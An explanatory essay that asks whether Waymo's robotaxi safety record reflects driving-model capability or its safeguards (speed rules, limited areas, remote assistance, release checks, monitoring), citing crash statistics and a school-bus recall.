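A crash rate alone can't distinguish a superb driving model from a mediocre one with better safeguards. A rate of 0.01 serious crashes per million miles could come from a model that makes 0.02 dangerous errors per million miles, with safeguards that stop half of them, or from a model that makes 10, with safeguards that stop 99.9%.

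Waymo's safeguards are substantial. It limits where its cars operate, and the cities it serves have little snow. It designs the cars to obey speed limits and assesses each new release against a set of safety criteria. Remote staff answer queries that cars send in unusual situations, and Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The January school-bus case shows that remote help can also make things worse.

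Comparing operators with different safeguards could separate some of these effects. Suppose two companies have similar driving software, but only one has remote assistants. If the company without them had twice Waymo's injury rate, each would need to drive about 35 million miles for a good chance of detecting the difference. For serious injuries, each would need about 2 billion. They would also have to drive on similar streets. Companies with different safeguards usually have different sensors and training data as well. Cruise, for instance, differed from Waymo in many ways besides its rule about pulling over after a crash.

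A company could measure the effect of a software update by installing it first in randomly chosen cars from its fleet. Waymo installed the school-bus correction gradually over 12 days, so for a short time some cars had it and others didn't. With random assignment and a longer delay between the two groups, a company could compare how often each group passed a stopped bus. Delaying a correction to a known danger for this purpose would be unethical, but the method would be reasonable for a new safeguard whose benefit is uncertain.

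After the crash in Tempe, Volvo simulated what its factory emergency brake would have done. A robotaxi company could similarly replay thousands of difficult situations in simulation with one safeguard switched off at a time, though the results would depend on how realistically the simulator reproduced other drivers and pedestrians. Detailed logs could also show how often a monitor or a remote assistant changed what the car was about to do.

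### Does the record vindicate capability?

Waymo's data give good support to the view that capability is what matters. The biggest reductions are in crashes where skill should matter most. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. A car about to be hit from the side has a second or two to react, which is far too short for a remote assistant to help. Good perception, prediction and steering must explain much of the reduction.

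Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varied by crash type and was only 48% for rear-end crashes. These include cases where a human driver hits a Waymo car from behind, which the car's driving system can do less to prevent.

This evidence makes it unlikely that Waymo achieved its record with a model like the mediocre one in the example above. It also weakens any claim that learned components are too unpredictable for serious work. Each year of delay in replacing human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates probably results in more deaths.

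Part of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers comes from factors other than learned skill. A driver who never speeds, drinks or looks at a phone would avoid many crashes even with average ability, and engineers can program the speed limit as a rule. Nobody has published results for a similar fleet running the same driving model without the speed rules, restricted area, release checks and monitoring. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that a capable model with extensive safety engineering can be much safer than people, but it doesn't show how safe the model would be without that engineering.

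The recalls give some idea of what safety engineering contributes. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, presumably to improve the predictions. The change led cars to drive past school buses, and Waymo's staff discovered this because they were monitoring the fleet for more than crashes.
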